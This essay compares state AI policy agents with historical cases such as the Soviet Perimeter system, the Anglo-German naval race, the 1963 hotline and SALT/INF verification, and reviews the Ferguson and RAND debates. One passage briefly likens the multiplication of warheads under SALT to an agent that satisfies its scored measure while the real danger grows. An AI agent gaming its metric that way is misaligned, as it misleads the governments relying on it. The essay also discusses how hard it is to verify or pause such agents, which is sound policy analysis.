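Accounts conflict on how automatic the Soviet Perimeter system was. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, said three conditions had to be met: the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the links to the General Staff were dead. Even then, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. But a retired general told an American interviewer in the early 1990s that the system could fire with nobody left to command it.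 A fully automatic design may have existed only on paper. Russian commanders have since said Perimeter is still in service, but have not explained whether people still have to approve a launch.

Strangely, Moscow never told Washington about the system, even though a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. The American analyst Bruce Blair made the system public only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

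According to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who sees an alarm has to choose between launching at once, which would be a catastrophe if the alarm is false, and waiting, which may mean losing the missiles if it is real. Suppose he rates the harm of launching on a false alarm at 100 and the harm of losing the power to retaliate at 50. If p is the probability that the attack is real, he will launch when 50p is more than 100(1 − p), or when p is above 67 per cent. If Perimeter makes retaliation nearly certain anyway, the harm from waiting might fall to 5, and he would launch only if p were above 95 per cent.

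This is plausible, though its source has an obvious interest in describing his life's work as a safety measure. The secrecy may also have had more ordinary causes, such as habit or fear that the Americans would target the command rockets.

If Yarynich was right, delegation can slow a crisis down. A government could also use AI agents this way, by having them protect its ability to respond later instead of responding for it. For example, a state whose agents could quickly restore a damaged power grid would have less need to hit back in the first ten seconds. The effect depends on leaders trusting the system and the system never firing by mistake.

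### The Anglo-German naval race

Some rivalries are not decided within a few hours. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made earlier ones nearly obsolete. Britain's large lead in older ships then mattered much less, which gave Germany a chance to compete.

Germany's naval secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, had the building programme written into law so that parliament could not cut it each year. From 1908, the law provided for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Britain could read the law, and its attachés could count hulls in the shipyards. Yet in 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than the law said, and warned that it might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. They had been arguing over whether to order four ships that year or six, and eventually ordered eight. Germany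 had nine in service in the spring of 1912. The managing director of a British arms company that wanted naval orders was among those who had encouraged the alarm.

In 1912, Winston Churchill, who now ran the navy, announced a rule that Britain would keep 60 per cent more of the new ships than Germany's existing law provided for, and would build two for every extra ship Germany added. Building two for one is a very strong reaction, but the race slowed because Germany had begun to spend on its army instead. In August 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17.

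Budgets and shipyards set the pace of the Anglo-German naval race. Each round took about a year, and a ship took two or three to build, so parliaments could debate the cost while there was still time to change plans. The two governments tried to agree on limits and failed, even though ships are easy to count. In 1912, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. The main obstacle was political rather than a problem of verification, and better ways to inspect a rival's AI agent would not remove an obstacle of that kind.

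### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 alarmed both superpowers about how slowly they communicated. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and translate Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. By the time the Americans had considered a reply, a second, tougher message had arrived. Khrushchev eventually used Moscow radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles, because it was quicker than the diplomatic channel.

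The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language, which lowered the risk of a careless remark or a bad translation. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock to detect faults.

The first serious use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, resembles what an AI incident channel is supposed to do. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet government that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack. Soviet forces were watching the area and could see whether the aircraft did as he said.

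The hotline let leaders exchange messages faster, but they still needed time to read them and think. If two AI agents exchange a hundred moves while an interpreter is translating the first paragraph of a message, leaders can use a hotline only to deal with the consequences. A channel for AI incidents would work better if either side could use it to pause the agents' exchange, but the two governments would first have to agree on how their agents respond to a pause message.

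### What arms inspectors could count

The first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. On land, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618. Negotiators chose launchers because silos are large enough for satellites to photograph. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and neither had to admit inspectors.

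The first SALT agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, which satellites could not see. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, so 1,650 warheads counted as only 550 launchers. The Soviet Union later put up to ten on each of its largest missiles. Like an agent scored on the trade balance, each government satisfied the measure while the danger it stood for grew. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, dealt with this partly by counting every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if either side had ever tested that type with several.

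The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits. The complete ban made the inspectors' work easier than a limit would have, because any missile they found was proof of a violation.

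The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore lived outside the plant for 13 years, checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could X-ray some of the containers as they left. The inspectors got the information they needed without seeing the production line.

Verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked because missiles are big, take months to make and come from a small number of known factories. It worked less well when the dispute was about what a missile could do. The United States accused Russia of fielding a cruise missile with a forbidden range, and in January 2019 Russia displayed parts of the missile to rebut the charge. American officials replied that a missile's range can't be determined from its exterior, and the United States left the treaty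 that August. Verifying what an AI agent is set to pursue poses the same difficulty from the start, because its goals can't be seen from the outside either.

A ban might still be easier to check than a limit. For example, two governments could agree that no agent may hold the credentials to change a customs rate. If an inspector found even one agent with those credentials, that would be a violation. The INF Treaty took roughly this approach to missiles, although credentials are far easier to create.

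### Where AI agents resemble these cases and where they differ

The clearest resemblance to earlier rivalries is the fear of delay. The German staff in 1914, the British cabinet in 1909 and the KGB in 1981 all thought that a rival was pulling ahead and that waiting was becoming more dangerous. The British and Soviet fears were greater than the facts justified. The German fear of Russian growth is harder to dismiss, which makes 1914 the most worrying precedent. Governments that suspect a rival of automating its decisions would also be guessing, with less evidence than the British could gather from German shipyards.

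Rules made in advance have also limited leaders' choices in a crisis. Moltke's planners had not prepared for a war in the east alone, and the Russian staff had no good plan for a partial mobilisation, so in the crisis of 1914 both told their rulers that the option they wanted did not exist. Limits written for an AI agent could likewise leave a minister without the option they want.

Unlike railway plans, agents can adapt. A capable agent could draw up a new deployment overnight, such as the eastern one the Kaiser wanted in 1914. This flexibility is an advantage, but it also means that a rival can't study the plan for years and know what to expect, as the French partly could with Germany's.

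Arms companies built many of the warships of 1909 and lobbied for more, so private suppliers have had a role in state rivalries before. But those companies could not change how a battleship behaved after delivery, whereas an AI company can change how a ministry's agent behaves with an update. The difference in cost is greater. HMS *Dreadnought* cost nearly £1.8 million and occupied a dockyard for over a year, while a second copy of an agent costs little more than the computer it runs on.

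The most important difference is pace. The naval race had gone through about seven annual rounds by 1913, with an election or a budget crisis in between. Agents that respond to each other every hour would complete seven rounds in a working day. Only nuclear alarms moved faster, and in those cases both governments kept people in the decision and built in second sources of evidence.

None of the nuclear cases ended in nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that such crises are safe. If each crisis had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five in a series of five would avoid it.

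### Who uses the comparison, and who rejects it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) makes the most direct case that the Cold War is a guide to AI. He compares the present American lead with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software. China had nothing like it at the time, and he thinks Beijing could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and move first, perhaps by taking control of shipping to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He wants the two countries to skip the years of brinkmanship and go straight to détente, with an arms-control agreement on AI and a regime to stop the spread of models as powerful as Mythos.

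Ferguson argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and it refused partly because it did not want to be frozen in second place. Ferguson himself says that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, which is why the first agreements came only in the 1970s. The American lead may also be much shorter this time. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, while Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. He does not explain how inspectors would verify an agreement, although the American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk since he wrote.

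In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) mostly doubt that traditional arms control would suit AI. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give an explanation that also fits the missile treaties well. Nuclear weapons need visible facilities that have few other uses. AI is used throughout the economy, and its military and civilian versions are often the same, so a state would have to look deep into its rival's military and commercial secrets to verify limits. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

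Vaynman and Volpe still favour governance, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. A similar scheme could help with policy agents. If governments marked their AI agents in a way other states could check, State B would have some reason to treat an unmarked intruder as a company's accident. The weakness is that a government that wanted to attack in secret would leave the mark off.

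The other contributors disagree about the kind of danger to expect. James Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep some systems off every network. If so, Cold War restraint should survive at the highest levels of escalation, and agents could do harm only through tariffs, sanctions and cyber operations. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could still start a war. Sarah Kreps expects the danger to be greatest while nobody knows what the other side has, and thinks a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that speed is making developers careless. The naval scare of 1909 offers some support for Kreps, because the alarm faded once Britain could count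 the finished ships, although an agent's objective may never become visible in that way.

### The cases side by side

The table sets out the answers to the five questions.

| Case | What governments handed over | Speed | Could the rival see the rule? | Could leaders stop it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation, 1914 | The order and timing of military steps | Days | In outline | Yes, but their staffs said that they couldn't | World war, with the part played by timetables still in dispute |
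| Naval race, 1906–1914 | The yearly number of ships, fixed by German law | A year per round | Yes, though Britain feared secret ships | Yes, through budgets | It slowed from 1912, before the war |
| RYAN, 1981–1991 | The weighing of signs of attack, in plan only | Days or weeks | No | Yes | Moscow closed it in 1991 |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | The detection of missiles | Minutes | No | Yes, and the duty officer judged it false | No response |
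| Perimeter, from about 1985 | Part of the decision to retaliate, how much is unclear | Minutes | No, until 1993 | Yes, before an attack | Reportedly still in service |
| Hotline, from 1963 | Nothing | Minutes to hours | Yes | Not applicable | Still in use, in modern form |
| SALT and INF, 1972–2019 | Nothing, but treaties capped or banned weapons | Years | Yes, by design | Yes, by withdrawing | 2,692 missiles destroyed, then a dispute that ended the INF Treaty |
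| AI agents that choose policy | The choice of tariffs, sanctions or cyber responses | Seconds to days | The instructions perhaps, the objective hardly | Yes, but each side may fear to stop first | No known case |
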